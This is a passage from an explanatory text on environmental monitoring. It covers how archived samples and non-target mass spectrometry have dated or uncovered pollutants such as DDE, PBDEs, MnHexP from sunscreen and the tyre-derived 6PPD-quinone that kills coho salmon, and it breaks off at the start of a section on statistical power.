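A record of lake ice or rainfall starts when someone first wrote down an observation. Stored samples can provide earlier measurements, because chemists can now measure things in them that nobody could measure when they were collected. If museum staff have frozen fish from the same lake every autumn since 1985, a chemist who learns to detect a new compound can trace it through forty years of fish within weeks. Using one instrument and one method for the whole series also avoids the equipment changes that complicate ozone and ice records. Jensen used museum eagle feathers this way to date his unknown compounds.

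### Eggs from collectors' cabinets

In 1961 and 1962, Derek Ratcliffe of the Nature Conservancy, then the British government's conservation body, ran a national survey of peregrine falcons. Pigeon racers had complained that the falcons were killing their birds, but the survey showed that peregrines were disappearing from much of Britain. Broken eggs had once been rare in nests, but Ratcliffe had been finding them. He suspected the shells had become weaker, but no one had been monitoring their thickness.

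Egg collectors had kept the evidence without meaning to. They blew out the contents through a small hole and recorded where and when they had taken each egg. Ratcliffe could not easily measure the thickness of an intact shell, so he weighed it and allowed for its size:

index = weight in milligrams ÷ (length × breadth in millimetres)

For example, a shell measuring 51 by 41 millimetres and weighing 3,800 milligrams has an index of 1.82. A shell of the same size weighing 3,100 milligrams has an index of 1.48, about 18 per cent lower.

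Ratcliffe reported in *Nature* in 1967 that the index for British peregrines had fallen by about a fifth, starting abruptly around 1947. The true change may have been larger, since the thinnest eggs would have broken before a collector could take them. In 1968 Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported in *Science* that the shells of three declining American birds of prey had thinned by 19 per cent or more, also starting in 1947.

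The date matched the spread of DDT, but many other products also came into use after the war. Experiments on captive birds then showed that DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, makes shells thinner. In 1974 David Peakall reported finding DDE in peregrine eggs from 1948, so the old shells also helped to identify the cause. DDT does not explain all the thinning found in old shells, however. In 1998 Rhys Green, who later worked on the vultures, found that the shells of several British thrush species had been thinning since the nineteenth century, long before DDT was in use.

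### How a specimen bank works

Ratcliffe was lucky that collectors had kept the right eggs. A specimen bank stores environmental or human samples under stable conditions for analyses that no one can yet foresee. According to *Journeys in time for environmental protection*, an overview by the German Environment Agency (UBA), the German Environmental Specimen Bank started in 1981 and has more than 500,000 samples. Politicians and scientists wanted a way to check whether new pollution laws were working.

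The bank's staff collect 15 types of sample from plants and animals in 14 areas, which include coasts, rivers, farmland, forests and cities. Researchers can compare sites in national parks with sites near towns. Once a year, the bank also collects blood and a full day's urine from 120 student volunteers aged 20 to 29 in each of four cities.

Collectors follow a written procedure for each species. *Assessment of seafood contamination under the marine strategy framework directive* describes the procedure for eelpout, a coastal fish. Collectors catch eelpout in May or June, before mating, because breeding fish move fat into their eggs and contaminants move with the fat. If they caught eelpout before mating one year and after mating the next, a chemist might mistake an effect of breeding for a change in pollution.

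The collectors freeze the material at once over liquid nitrogen and keep it frozen on the way to the archive. Staff there grind it into a powder with grains of about 0.2 millimetres, as *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change* explains. One sample can combine hundreds or thousands of animals or leaves. Staff mix the powder thoroughly and divide it into nearly identical portions of about 10 grams, so 1 to 2 kilograms yields 100 to 200. A chemist who analyses a portion in 2040 should be able to compare the result directly with one obtained in 1990.

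Mixing samples hides differences between individuals. If one fish in twenty contains 200 nanograms of a chemical per gram and the others contain none, the mixed powder contains only 10 nanograms per gram. The bank therefore stores each person's samples separately.

The staff test some portions immediately for known pollutants and keep the rest below −150 °C, where chemical change almost stops. The German Environmental Specimen Bank's *Archive* says the environment ministry owns the samples and may release them to outside researchers under certain conditions. The rules matter because most tests destroy the portion tested.

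Whether or not anyone asks for a sample, the bank has to pay for fieldwork every year and keep replacing the liquid nitrogen that evaporates. A researcher who wants forty years of data pays for little more than the laboratory work.

The Swedish Museum of Natural History has the oldest bank of this kind, with systematic collections from the 1960s. It keeps tissue from individual animals, so researchers can compare an animal's contamination with its age or sex. Much of the tissue is in ordinary freezers, which are cheaper to run than tanks of liquid nitrogen, but less stable compounds are more likely to break down at the higher temperature.

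Later scientists have also used the samples in ways the founders could not have planned. The animals and leaves that the German bank collected for chemical tests also carry DNA from other organisms around them, which *Archived natural DNA samplers* used to trace changes in biodiversity.

### Flame retardants in breast milk

Manufacturers added PBDEs (polybrominated diphenyl ethers) to foam, plastics and textiles to make them burn less easily. Swedish chemists reported PBDEs in river fish in 1981, but the finding did not show how much people were taking in.

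Daiva Meironyté, Koidu Norén and Åke Bergman measured PBDEs in stored breast milk that mothers in Stockholm had given at eight periods between 1972 and 1997. They reported in 1999 that the concentration had risen 57-fold, from 0.07 to 4.02 nanograms per gram of milk fat, doubling about every four years on average.

Such a rise could be false if PBDEs had slowly broken down in the freezer, because the oldest samples would then contain the least. But the older milk contained more PCBs and DDT than the newer milk, which makes general decay unlikely. This does not rule out a loss that affected only PBDEs.

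Different stored materials can give different dates for a chemical's peak. PBDEs peaked in the 1980s in guillemot eggs from the Baltic but were still rising in the 1990s in human milk from Stockholm. The birds took in PBDEs from fish, whereas people were also exposed through treated furniture and electronics, which could last for many years. The European Union banned two of the main PBDE products in 2004. Chemists had known since 1981 that the compounds were escaping into the environment, but until they analysed the stored milk they had no evidence of how quickly human exposure was doubling.

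### Plastic among the plankton

Since 1931, merchant ships have towed a device called the Continuous Plankton Recorder, which filters seawater through a moving band of silk. Biologists count the plankton on the silk and store the silk in preservative. Richard Thompson of the University of Plymouth and colleagues used this archive for *Lost at Sea*, published in *Science* in 2004. They had found tiny pieces of plastic in sediment from British shores and wanted to know how long such pieces had been in the sea.

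The team examined silks from two routes, one between Aberdeen and Shetland and one towards Iceland. They used infrared light to identify the materials, since each type of plastic absorbs a different set of wavelengths. They found plastic in samples from the 1960s onwards, and significantly more in the 1980s and 1990s than in the two decades before.

Analysts had examined these silks under microscopes for decades to count plankton. The archive was better for showing how the amount of plastic changed over time than for measuring the total. The gaps in the silk are about a quarter of a millimetre wide, so many smaller pieces would have passed through. Fibres from ropes or clothing could also have contaminated the samples.

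### A banned plasticiser in children's urine

Phthalates are chemicals that make plastic flexible. Several harm reproduction, and the European Union banned one of these, di-n-hexyl phthalate (DnHexP), from cosmetics and restricted its other uses. The body quickly converts DnHexP into mono-n-hexyl phthalate (MnHexP), which it excretes in urine.

Every three years since 2011, North Rhine-Westphalia's environment agency, LANUV, has tested the urine of about 250 children aged two to six. LANUV's *Bestimmung von Schadstoffen und Schadstoffmetaboliten im Urin von 2- bis 6-jährigen Kindern* (2024) explains that the agency did not routinely test for MnHexP because the EU had restricted DnHexP and manufacturers had produced little of it. Then a journalist had some people's urine tested during her research, and the laboratory found MnHexP.

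In late 2023, LANUV had its samples from 2020/21 tested again and found MnHexP in most of them. It then tested stored samples from 2017/18 to narrow down when exposure had begun (LANUV, *Neue Funde von Weichmacher im Kinderurin*, 2024). The average concentration had risen from 0.28 micrograms per litre in 2017/18 to 2.09 in 2020/21. The national agency also tested stored urine from 2015–17 and found MnHexP in about a quarter of it, so exposure dated back at least that far (UBA, 2024).

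| People tested in Germany | Samples collected | Share with MnHexP |
|---|---|---|
| 361 children and teenagers | 2015–17 | 24% |
| 251 young children, North Rhine-Westphalia | 2017/18 | 26% |
| 250 young children, North Rhine-Westphalia | 2020/21 | 61% |
| About 1,600 adults | 2023–24 | 29% |
| 250 young children, North Rhine-Westphalia | 2023/24 | 55% |
| 259 children and teenagers | April–July 2025 | 92% |

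Part of the apparent rise from 26 to 61 per cent could be due to collecting samples in different months. In the adult survey, UBA found MnHexP in fewer than 10 per cent of winter samples but at times in more than half of summer samples, a larger difference than the rise itself. All the 2025 samples came from spring and summer, which must account for some of the 92 per cent.

Detection limits also affect how often a chemical is found. Frederiksen, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Extensive exposure to di-n-hexyl phthalate with significant seasonal variation*, found MnHexP in 84 per cent of 1,591 Danish samples from 2016–2022. Their method could detect as little as 0.04 micrograms per litre, while LANUV counted only concentrations of at least 0.2.

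### Why the national specimen bank missed it

In *MnHexP* (February 2024), Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) reported that chemists had not detected MnHexP in samples from the German Environmental Specimen Bank, the latest of which dated from January 2020. In *Plasticizer exposure in Germany from 1988 to 2022*, Kasper-Sonnenberg, Pälmke and colleagues (2025) tested 420 of the bank's urine samples from 2014–2022 for a wider range of phthalates. They called exposure to the harmful phthalates they had added to the testing "generally negligible".

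This was probably true of students in winter, when the bank collected its urine. Scherer, Scherer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the exposure to the UV filter DHHB in urine samples* that winter samples reveal little about sunscreen. Collecting at the same time every year kept the series consistent, but the archive missed summer exposure to sunscreen.

### Tracing MnHexP to sunscreen

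LANUV had found the compound in towns and countryside across the state, with no link to where a child lived, which suggested that it came from a widely sold product. Food was an unlikely source because BfR had reported no detectable DnHexP in tests of 226 foods. The summer peak and the survey questionnaires suggested sunscreen, and investigators began to suspect DHHB, an ingredient that absorbs ultraviolet light.

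Chovolou's *Schadstoffbelastung von Kindern in NRW* shows how the impurity forms. Manufacturers make DHHB from phthalic anhydride and later use hexanol to attach a chain of six carbon atoms. Any leftover phthalic anhydride can react with the hexanol to form DnHexP.

Umweltministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Neue Untersuchungen bestätigen Zusammenhang zwischen Weichmachern in Kinderurin und Verwendung von Sonnenschutzmitteln* (2025) reports that state laboratories found DnHexP in all twelve samples of raw DHHB they tested. Ten samples contained between 9.9 and 69.7 milligrams per kilogram, and two contained more than 100. Sunscreen may contain up to 10 per cent DHHB, so the ten less contaminated samples would add at most about 1 to 7 milligrams of DnHexP per kilogram of sunscreen. The laboratories found 0.8 to 5.9 milligrams of DnHexP per kilogram in six of 42 sunscreens and none in the rest,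 although 31 of the 42 contained DHHB. Smaller amounts may have escaped detection.

Children with breakdown products of DHHB in their urine also tended to have MnHexP. At least a third of the children had the DHHB breakdown products without MnHexP, which suggests that some manufacturers were already using cleaner DHHB.

More direct evidence came from an earlier experiment in which volunteers had swallowed DHHB so that researchers could study how the body processes it. Scherer and colleagues looked again at the results for DnHexP and found that people who had taken more DHHB had excreted more DnHexP breakdown products. Chovolou gives the doses for five volunteers as 0.295 milligrams of DHHB and 0.020 micrograms of DnHexP per kilogram of body weight, which works out to about 68 milligrams of DnHexP per kilogram of DHHB. This is within the range that the state laboratories later measured.

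Scherer and colleagues tested 250 of the specimen bank's urine samples from 2000–2021 and found that the earliest ones containing breakdown products specific to DHHB were from 2012. People were therefore taking in DHHB by then, though the winter samples could not show when contaminated DHHB first appeared.

### How much the children had taken in

Pirow, Bernauer and colleagues (2024), in *Mono-n-hexyl phthalate*, estimated the children's daily intake of DnHexP from their urine:

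intake = C × Q ÷ f × (334.45 ÷ 250.29)

C is the concentration of MnHexP, Q is the daily volume of urine per kilogram of body weight (0.03 litres for young children), and f is the share of a dose that is excreted as MnHexP. The last term corrects for the difference in weight between the two molecules. The highest concentration in 2020/21, 46.18 micrograms per litre, gives an intake of 2.7 micrograms per kilogram a day if f is 0.69, and 4.1 if f is 0.45, the rough figure from the volunteers.

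BfR's provisional tolerable intake is 63 micrograms, based on reduced testosterone production in rat foetuses. The national commission on human biomonitoring set a stricter level of 60 micrograms per litre of urine, which corresponds to an intake of about 3.5 micrograms. Two of the 250 children in 2023/24 exceeded the urine level. A low figure for one phthalate is only partly reassuring, because children take in several that have similar effects.

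The same study's figures suggest that sunscreen could supply enough DnHexP to explain most of the results. A young child who uses a lot might apply 0.97 grams per kilogram of body weight a day. If the sunscreen contains 16 milligrams of DnHexP per kilogram and 5 per cent passes through the skin, the child absorbs 0.78 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The estimated intake of 95 per cent of the children in 2020/21 was at most 0.51 micrograms per kilogram a day.

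UBA's *Exposure to Banned Plasticiser Persists Among Children, Teenagers* says that from January 2027 sunscreen sold in the EU may contain no more than 1 milligram of DnHexP per kilogram. The EU's scientific committee had proposed a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram of DHHB, which would allow at most 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of sunscreen, so the agency may have confused the two limits. German authorities advise people to keep using sunscreen, because the risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet light is well established.

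### What can go wrong with stored material

Plastic tubes may release phthalates, which could contaminate stored samples. Scherer and colleagues also measured oxidised forms of MnHexP, which come from the body rather than the tube. The seasonal pattern is further evidence against contamination, because tubes would presumably release as much in January as in July.

Decay is harder to detect when it affects only some compounds. It can make a steady level look like a rise, because the oldest samples have had the most time to lose the compound. Differences in handling cause similar problems when researchers combine archives, and Guardans (2024) advises taking care with this in studies of persistent pollutants.

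Some questions can't be answered because there are no suitable samples, as with summer urine in the German bank. Answering others would use up too much of the remaining material, since every study reduces the supply. *A New Approach to Standardize Multicenter Studies* lists 20 containers of blood, plasma and urine put into long-term storage for each volunteer.

Consent is difficult because nobody can tell a volunteer exactly what later scientists will test for. The German bank sends volunteers the results of its immediate tests and then removes their personal details. This protects their privacy, but a researcher who finds something worrying twenty years later cannot warn them or ask what products they used.

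### Testing old samples before anyone is suspicious

In most of these cases, people examined the archived samples because they had already noticed a problem elsewhere, such as Ratcliffe's broken eggs or the plastic on British shores. The samples then helped to date the problem, but they had provided no warning before anyone examined them. The first warning about MnHexP came from a journalist, although LANUV calls its survey an early-warning system.

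Routine tests with a wide range of methods can change this. In 2017, UBA commissioned a method for detecting banned phthalates in urine, to check that people were no longer exposed to them. The method was ready in 2020, and UBA included MnHexP in the adult survey it began in May 2023, so UBA would probably have found the problem without the journalist. If LANUV had used the method on its stored samples in 2020, it could have found MnHexP about three years earlier.

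Archives can also provide the first evidence of a contaminant. *First evidence of anticoagulant rodenticides in fish and suspended particulate matter* found rat poisons in German fish by testing bream from the specimen bank, including samples from 17 sites in 2011 and 18 in 2015. Chemists had to decide in advance which poisons to test for. Broader screening relies less on such choices, and laboratories can store the resulting spectra digitally and search them again without using more of the sample.

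Regular re-testing works only if the archive contains samples from the right people, places and seasons. Chemists would probably have found very little MnHexP in the German bank's winter urine samples even if they had tested for it every year.

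## Screening samples for every compound present

Re-testing stored urine for one plasticiser will not reveal a second one unless the test covers it. Non-target screening partly removes this limit because the chemist records every compound the instrument can detect, then tries to identify the unknown ones. Jensen did something similar by hand when he worked out that up to fourteen unexplained peaks were PCBs. A modern instrument can produce thousands of signals from one water sample, so chemists must choose a few to pursue.

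Hollender, an environmental chemist in Zurich, distinguishes three kinds of search (Hollender, 2017). In a target search, the laboratory has a pure reference sample of each compound it is looking for. In a suspect search, it has no reference samples but expects certain compounds and looks for their exact masses. A non-target search looks for all other compounds, about which the chemist has no prior information. Laboratories often run all three on the same data.

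### From a water sample to a list of features

The laboratory usually concentrates the sample first, for example by passing the water through a cartridge that traps dissolved compounds and then washing them off with methanol. When screening, chemists clean the sample as little as possible because every cleaning step may remove a compound of interest, whereas for a test of ten pesticides they would choose conditions that suit those ten.

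Liquid chromatography then separates the mixture, and the compounds enter the mass spectrometer through an electrically charged spray, as PFOS did in the wildlife surveys. Some molecules gain a hydrogen ion in the spray and become positive, while others lose one and become negative. Laboratories often analyze each sample for both positive and negative ions.

The instrument repeatedly scans a wide range of masses. Software detects masses whose signal rises and falls as a compound leaves the column, and records each as a feature, defined by its mass and the time it appeared. One compound can produce several features, because some of its molecules contain a heavy carbon atom or pick up sodium instead of hydrogen, so a sample can have far more features than compounds.

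Some features come from the laboratory or the person who took the sample. Insect repellent can be half DEET, at least a million times the concentration in a typical environmental sample, so a trace on someone's hand can contaminate a bottle. To catch this contamination, chemists put pure water through the whole procedure and discard features that are about as strong in this blank as in the sample.

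They then choose a few of the remaining features, work out a molecular formula for each, and try to identify the compound by comparing it with library spectra and a pure reference sample, much as they would after gas chromatography.

### What exact mass reveals

Most atoms do not weigh exact whole numbers. On a scale where the common form of carbon weighs exactly 12, hydrogen weighs 1.007825, nitrogen 14.003074 and oxygen 15.994914. Molecules with the same whole-number mass can therefore differ after the decimal point. ITRC's *Effect-Directed Nontarget Analysis Identifies 6PPD-q as Cause of Urban Runoff Mortality Syndrome*, a case study from an American coalition of environmental regulators, gives four compounds with a mass of 60 as an example:

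| Compound | Formula | Exact mass |
|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | C₂H₄O₂ | 60.0211 |
| Urea | CH₄N₂O | 60.0324 |
| Propan-1-ol | C₃H₈O | 60.0575 |
| Ethylenediamine | C₂H₈N₂ | 60.0687 |

An instrument that measures mass only to the nearest whole number cannot distinguish these. One accurate to 5 parts per million has an error of at most 0.0003 at this mass, so it separates them easily.

Larger molecules are harder to identify, because their atoms can combine in more ways. At mass 499, an accuracy of 5 parts per million leaves a margin of about 0.0025 either side (499 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000). Suppose a molecule has a measured mass of 499.2000 and contains only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, with no more than ten nitrogen and fifteen oxygen atoms. About 350 formulas have a whole-number mass of 499, but only four fall within the margin: C₃₀H₂₉NO₆, C₃₁H₂₅N₅O₂, C₁₈H₃₃N₃O₁₃ and C₁₄H₂₉N₉O₁₁. If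 the molecule could also contain sulphur, phosphorus, fluorine or chlorine, there are many more candidates, though isotope patterns like the one Jensen used for chlorine can exclude some.

The PFOS ion has a nominal mass of 499 and an exact mass of about 498.930. Fluorine, sulphur and oxygen atoms have masses slightly below a whole number, while hydrogen's is slightly above. Most organic molecules of this size contain enough hydrogen to have an exact mass above 499, so the mass alone suggests that PFOS is unusual.

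### Five levels of confidence

A formula does not show how the atoms are connected, and a list of "identified" compounds can mix firm results with guesses. Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry*, proposed a scale that many laboratories now use:

| Level | What the chemist has established |
|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass of interest |
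| 4 | A single molecular formula that fits |
| 3 | A tentative structure, with alternatives still possible |
| 2 | A probable structure, from a matching library spectrum (2a) or other evidence that leaves no likely alternative (2b) |
| 1 | A confirmed structure, because a pure reference sample gives the same result |

Alygizakis (2023) points out that the evidence behind an assigned level is still hard to convey concisely. Two laboratories might both report level 3, one with several matching fragments and the other with hardly any. Laboratories often can't assign level 1 to PFAS because few reference samples exist, so Charbonnet, McDonough and colleagues published a version of the scale with criteria specific to those compounds.

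### Coho salmon that died after rain

Coho salmon return from the Pacific to spawn in fresh water. For decades, people around Seattle saw adult coho in urban creeks swim in circles, gape at the surface, lose their balance and die soon after rain. In the most built-up catchments, 40 to 90 per cent of the returning fish could die before spawning. Creek restoration may have increased the deaths by attracting salmon to toxic water.

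The deaths were most common near busy roads, but runoff contains thousands of substances, and tests of the obvious pollutants had not reproduced them. Researchers at the Center for Urban Waters in Tacoma, working with other groups, found that the mixture of chemicals in creeks where the fish died resembled the mixtures in road runoff and in water that tyre particles had soaked in. *Treading Water* (McIntyre, Prat and colleagues, 2021) showed that this tyre water reproduced the syndrome in coho but not in chum salmon, a close relative.

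Tian, Zhao and colleagues soaked tread from nine new and used tyres to find the responsible compound (*A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, 2021). The water killed 98.5 per cent of 135 juvenile coho in 24-hour tests, typically within two to six hours. None of the 125 control fish died.

### From two thousand features to four

The researchers repeatedly split the mixture, exposed fish to each part, and kept only the part that killed them. This approach, called effect-directed analysis, let them discard most of the features without identifying them. They first found that heating the water or filtering it through sand did not make it safe, so the poison was stable and not attached to particles. Ion-exchange resins and a chemical that binds metals made no difference either, which ruled out metals and strongly charged compounds.

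Kolodziej (2021), who led the work, reports that the number of features detected in the toxic material fell from 2,216 to 1,355, 659, 225, 26 and finally 4 as the separation proceeded. The procedure took more than two years to develop.

ITRC reports that, with 225 features remaining, the team tried to identify the poison by searching for matches on a list of 258 tyre chemicals and another of about 30,000 environmental pollutants. They identified eleven compounds, including plasticisers and antioxidants, but no fish died when exposed to them at about five times the estimated concentrations.

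The researchers then passed the toxic material separately through three chromatography columns with different packings. Each column produced one lethal fraction containing more than 200 features in positive mode. A harmless compound might leave one column alongside the poison by chance, but was unlikely to do so on all three. Only four features in positive mode and three in negative mode appeared in all the lethal fractions. One compound's signal was about ten times stronger than the rest. The team obtained about 700 micrograms of a pink-magenta solid from 30 litres of tyre water by passing the material through the three columns in succession.

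### Identifying 6PPD-quinone

The compound's positive ion had a mass of 299.1752, which gave the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂. Of the chemical databases, PubChem contained 15,624 structures with that formula and ChemSpider contained 17,105, but software that predicts how molecules break up matched none of them to the observed fragments.

Tian and colleagues then considered that the poison might have formed from a tyre ingredient after manufacture. Reactions in the environment often add oxygen or remove hydrogen but leave the number of carbon and nitrogen atoms unchanged, so they searched an American government report on tyre rubber for compounds with eighteen carbon and two nitrogen atoms. They found 6PPD, C₁₈H₂₄N₂. The unknown compound had two fewer hydrogen atoms and two more oxygen atoms than 6PPD. Manufacturers worldwide add 6PPD to tyres, at 0.4 to 2 per cent of the tyre's mass, to protect the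 rubber from ozone.

They exposed 6PPD to ozone and obtained a product that matched the poison in mass, fragments and time on the column. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which Guy had used on fluorine compounds, confirmed that the two were the same ring compound, a quinone. Chemists had known of a product with this formula for forty years but had assigned it a different structure. Fish put in water containing the ozone-made compound died within five hours with the same symptoms.

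ITRC rates the identification at level 3 because no reference sample was yet for sale. This rating seems strict, since the team had made the compound and compared it directly with the one they had detected, but the scale does not count evidence from magnetic resonance.

### A lower lethal concentration

Tests on 160 juvenile coho suggested that 0.79 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre would kill half of them within a day. Whole tyre water and road runoff were lethal at almost the same 6PPD-quinone concentration, 0.82 micrograms per litre. If other substances had caused many of the deaths, the mixtures should have been lethal at a noticeably lower concentration of 6PPD-quinone.

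The researchers also reanalysed stored extracts of road runoff and creek water. Sixteen Seattle runoff samples contained between 0.8 and 19 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre. During three storms that killed adult coho, creek concentrations were near or above the lethal level, while samples from before and after those storms contained no detectable 6PPD-quinone.

The estimated lethal concentration later fell to 0.095 micrograms per litre, about an eighth of the first estimate. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* attributes the change to better analytical methods and commercial reference samples. The same error probably inflated the early creek readings, so the creeks were not necessarily eight times as dangerous as people had thought. The revision matters most for new measurements, because a creek containing 0.2 micrograms per litre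 would look safe by the old estimate but has about twice the lethal concentration by the new one.

Other fish species vary widely in their sensitivity to 6PPD-quinone. *Fragmentation Pattern-Based Screening Strategy* (2024) lists rainbow trout, brook trout and white-spotted char among the species it kills, whereas sockeye salmon survived runoff that killed coho. The study also used characteristic fragments of 6PPD-quinone to search for related compounds from other tyre antioxidants. In 2023 California required makers of tyres containing 6PPD to look for alternatives.

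### Daily screening on the Rhine

The salmon researchers were trying to explain an effect, but river authorities also use screening when nothing seems wrong. The Rhine and its tributaries provide drinking water for more than 20 million people, according to Eawag's *Target- and Non-target Screening of Organic Pollutants at the International Monitoring Station*. Since 1993 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt has run a monitoring station just across the German border at Weil am Rhein.

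According to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Bericht 2020 & 2021*, the station collects water over each 24-hour period, and the laboratory tests it for more than 400 known pollutants. The laboratory also compares each day's features with those of previous days, using software developed with Eawag, the Swiss water research institute. If a pollutant reaches the alarm level, the station warns waterworks downstream so they can stop drawing river water.

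In June 2016 the software flagged a feature with a mass of 150.104. *Detective Work on the Rhine River in Basel* (Ruppe, Griesshaber and colleagues, 2018) reports that it appeared to be N-(chloromethyl)triethylammonium, but the laboratory had no reference sample to confirm this. The laboratory tested water further upstream, including tributaries and wastewater treatment plants, and traced the compound to a company in a neighbouring canton. It was a previously unknown by-product of an industrial process, and the company made a reference sample for the laboratory.

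About 1.1 tonnes had entered the Rhine in a month. At a typical flow of about 1,000 cubic metres a second, that would average roughly 0.4 micrograms per litre. The company changed its process and eliminated the discharge. The station found an unknown pollutant before anyone reported harm, though the detection alone did not establish how harmful it was.

The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) has extended the approach. In a special survey in 2017, two students did the non-target analysis for their master's theses. ICPR reports that the work took so long that they covered only the March samples. ICPR's *Non-Target Screening in the Rhine basin* describes a more automated system, which began as a pilot project in 2021. It is meant to provide routine screening at eleven sites, using a shared method and a central server that processes the data. The partners plan to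 run it until at least 2029.

Most pollution alarms on the Rhine still concern known substances. The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) lists an unknown substance in three of the 32 events its alarm system recorded in 2024 and in two of the 20 recorded in 2025. Some of those five may have been visible slicks that needed no screening to detect.

### Searching old spectra for new suspects

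A chemist can look for a newly discovered compound in stored data files by entering its exact mass, expected time on the column and main fragments into software that searches each file for them. After the discovery of 6PPD-quinone, someone who had screened a creek in 2015 could search the file for a mass of 299.1752, even if the water sample no longer existed.

Laboratories already hold large collections of screening data. The Dutch water research institute KWR had ten years' worth by 2015, when it published *Datamining in non-target chemical suspect screening data*. NORMAN, a network of laboratories and research centres that study emerging pollutants, runs an online archive where members can deposit data in a common format and search the combined data. The network also pools lists of chemicals that might occur in the environment, as *The NORMAN Suspect List Exchange (NORMAN-SLE)* (2022)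 explains.

A compound may leave one laboratory's column after eight minutes and another's after eleven. To correct for this when comparing files, chemists run the same set of reference compounds in every laboratory. Older files may lack fragments for weak signals, since many instruments break up only the strongest ions in each scan. A search may then find the right mass but no evidence of the structure.

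The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) wants to build digital archives of fish and suspended river sediment alongside its frozen samples. Its report *Non-target screening in suspended particular matter and biota* (2024) found the screening method unsuitable for concentrations below about 1 nanogram per gram, and fish tissue was particularly difficult to screen. In a separate study, chemists screened archived sediment collected at two places on the Rhine between 2005 and 2022. They identified 332 compounds, 29 per cent of which showed rising trends at Koblenz.

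### Machine learning and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Identification takes so much time that chemists increasingly use machine learning for parts of it. CSI:FingerID, one of the programs the salmon researchers tried, learns from known compounds which fragments go with which parts of a molecule. It then ranks the structures in a database by how well they fit an unknown spectrum. If the right structure is missing from the database, the program can only rank wrong ones.

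Newer models also learn from spectra that nobody has identified. Roman Bushuiev, Tomáš Pluskal and colleagues described one called DreaMS in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2025. They trained it on millions of spectra by hiding some of the peaks and having the model predict them. It can group similar spectra, so a chemist who identifies one compound gets clues about related compounds. The model helps less with a compound unlike anything in the training data.

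A recent project at the University of Duisburg-Essen is an "anomaly index" for finding pollution hotspots along a river from screening data. Another model, trained on data from four laboratories, scores how much evidence supports an identification, which could make reports easier to compare.

Regulators mostly use screening to choose what to measure next. Ruppe (2026) lists non-target findings among the reasons for adding a substance to the Weil station's target list, especially for breakdown products. The Rhine screening project also contributes to the river management plan that European Union law requires. Authorities need a confirmed compound and a reliable concentration to enforce a limit, and screening alone rarely provides either.

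### What the method misses

Screening detects only the compounds that make it through every step of the analysis. Common methods lose the weedkiller glyphosate because it dissolves so readily in water that the usual cartridges and columns do not hold it. They also tend to miss the shortest PFAS. Molecules that do not form ions in the mass spectrometer's electrospray source produce no signal. Laboratories can add a second method, such as gas chromatography, but every method misses some compounds.

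Screening is also less sensitive than a method designed for one compound. This is a serious weakness when testing for substances such as pyrethroid insecticides and steroid hormones, which can do harm at extremely low concentrations. The same point about monitoring particularly toxic chemicals appears in a release from the German science news service idw about a 2025 *Science* paper by Bub and colleagues.

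Most features are never identified. In more than two years of work on water containing chemicals from tyres, the salmon researchers identified the poison and some of the other chemicals present with it, but left most of the roughly 2,000 features unexplained. They could set these aside because the fractions containing them did not kill fish. A river authority has no such test for most of the features in its samples.

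Signal strength is a poor guide to quantity because some compounds form ions more readily than others. At the same concentration, one compound can give a signal many times stronger than another. Without a reference sample, chemists can track whether a compound's signal rises or falls but can only roughly estimate its concentration. The revision for 6PPD-quinone shows that measurements can be quite inaccurate even when chemists have identified the compound.

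A mass spectrum does not show whether a compound is toxic. Using computer models that estimate toxicity from structure, researchers predicted that 47 per cent of the 332 compounds in the Rhine sediment were highly toxic to aquatic life in the short term. These predictions depend on earlier toxicity tests of similar chemicals. Effect-directed analysis tests toxicity directly, but ITRC warns that it worked well for the salmon because the poison killed them quickly at low concentrations. Most pollutants do slower, less obvious damage, and it is hard to test hundreds of fractions for an effect that takes two years to appear.

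### Choosing which features to examine

Since nobody can investigate every feature, laboratories use rules to choose. Each rule reflects an expectation about what a dangerous chemical will look like:

| Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Choose the strongest signals | Toxic compounds at low concentrations, or ones that form ions poorly |
| Choose sudden increases | Compounds that were already present at a steady level |
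| Choose matches on a suspect list | Unlisted by-products and breakdown products |
| Choose compounds containing chlorine or fluorine | Harmful compounds without them |
| Choose compounds with high predicted toxicity | Compounds that do harm in an unfamiliar way |

Several of these rules would not have flagged 6PPD-quinone. It contains neither chlorine nor fluorine, and the suspect lists did not help identify it. A rule flagging sudden increases might have caught it, but only in creeks sampled during storms.

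Bowles (2022), in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms*, argues that ranking chemicals by patterns from earlier disasters can miss hazards that don't fit those patterns. Regulators learned from DDT and PCBs to worry about compounds that dissolve in fat, so they measured how a chemical divided between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, to estimate how strongly it would accumulate. PFAS accumulate by binding to proteins instead, so that test missed the danger. Bowles also notes that almost every chemical then listed under the Stockholm Convention contained chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Chemists who rank features by resemblance to listed pollutants will therefore tend to find more compounds of the same kind.

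Without the rules, chemists would have thousands of features and no good way to decide which to examine first. They can instead use several rules with different weaknesses and spend some time on features that none of them selects. If a rule proves wrong, they can apply a different one to the stored spectra, provided the instrument recorded the missed compound.

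## How long a trend takes to show

Some of the rising trends that chemists found in archived Rhine sediment could be due to chance. Measurements that vary from year to year will sometimes rise for a while even when there is no underlying trend, and the same variation can hide a real increase for decades. Statisticians can estimate how long a record must be to distinguish a real trend from chance variation, but only if someone first states how large a change they want to detect.

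### False alarms, missed changes and power

Monitoring can raise a false alarm, by indicating a change that is not happening, or miss a real one. Statistical power is the probability that a monitoring design detects a real change of a given size. A survey with 80 per cent power to detect a fall of 2 per cent a year will miss one such fall in five.

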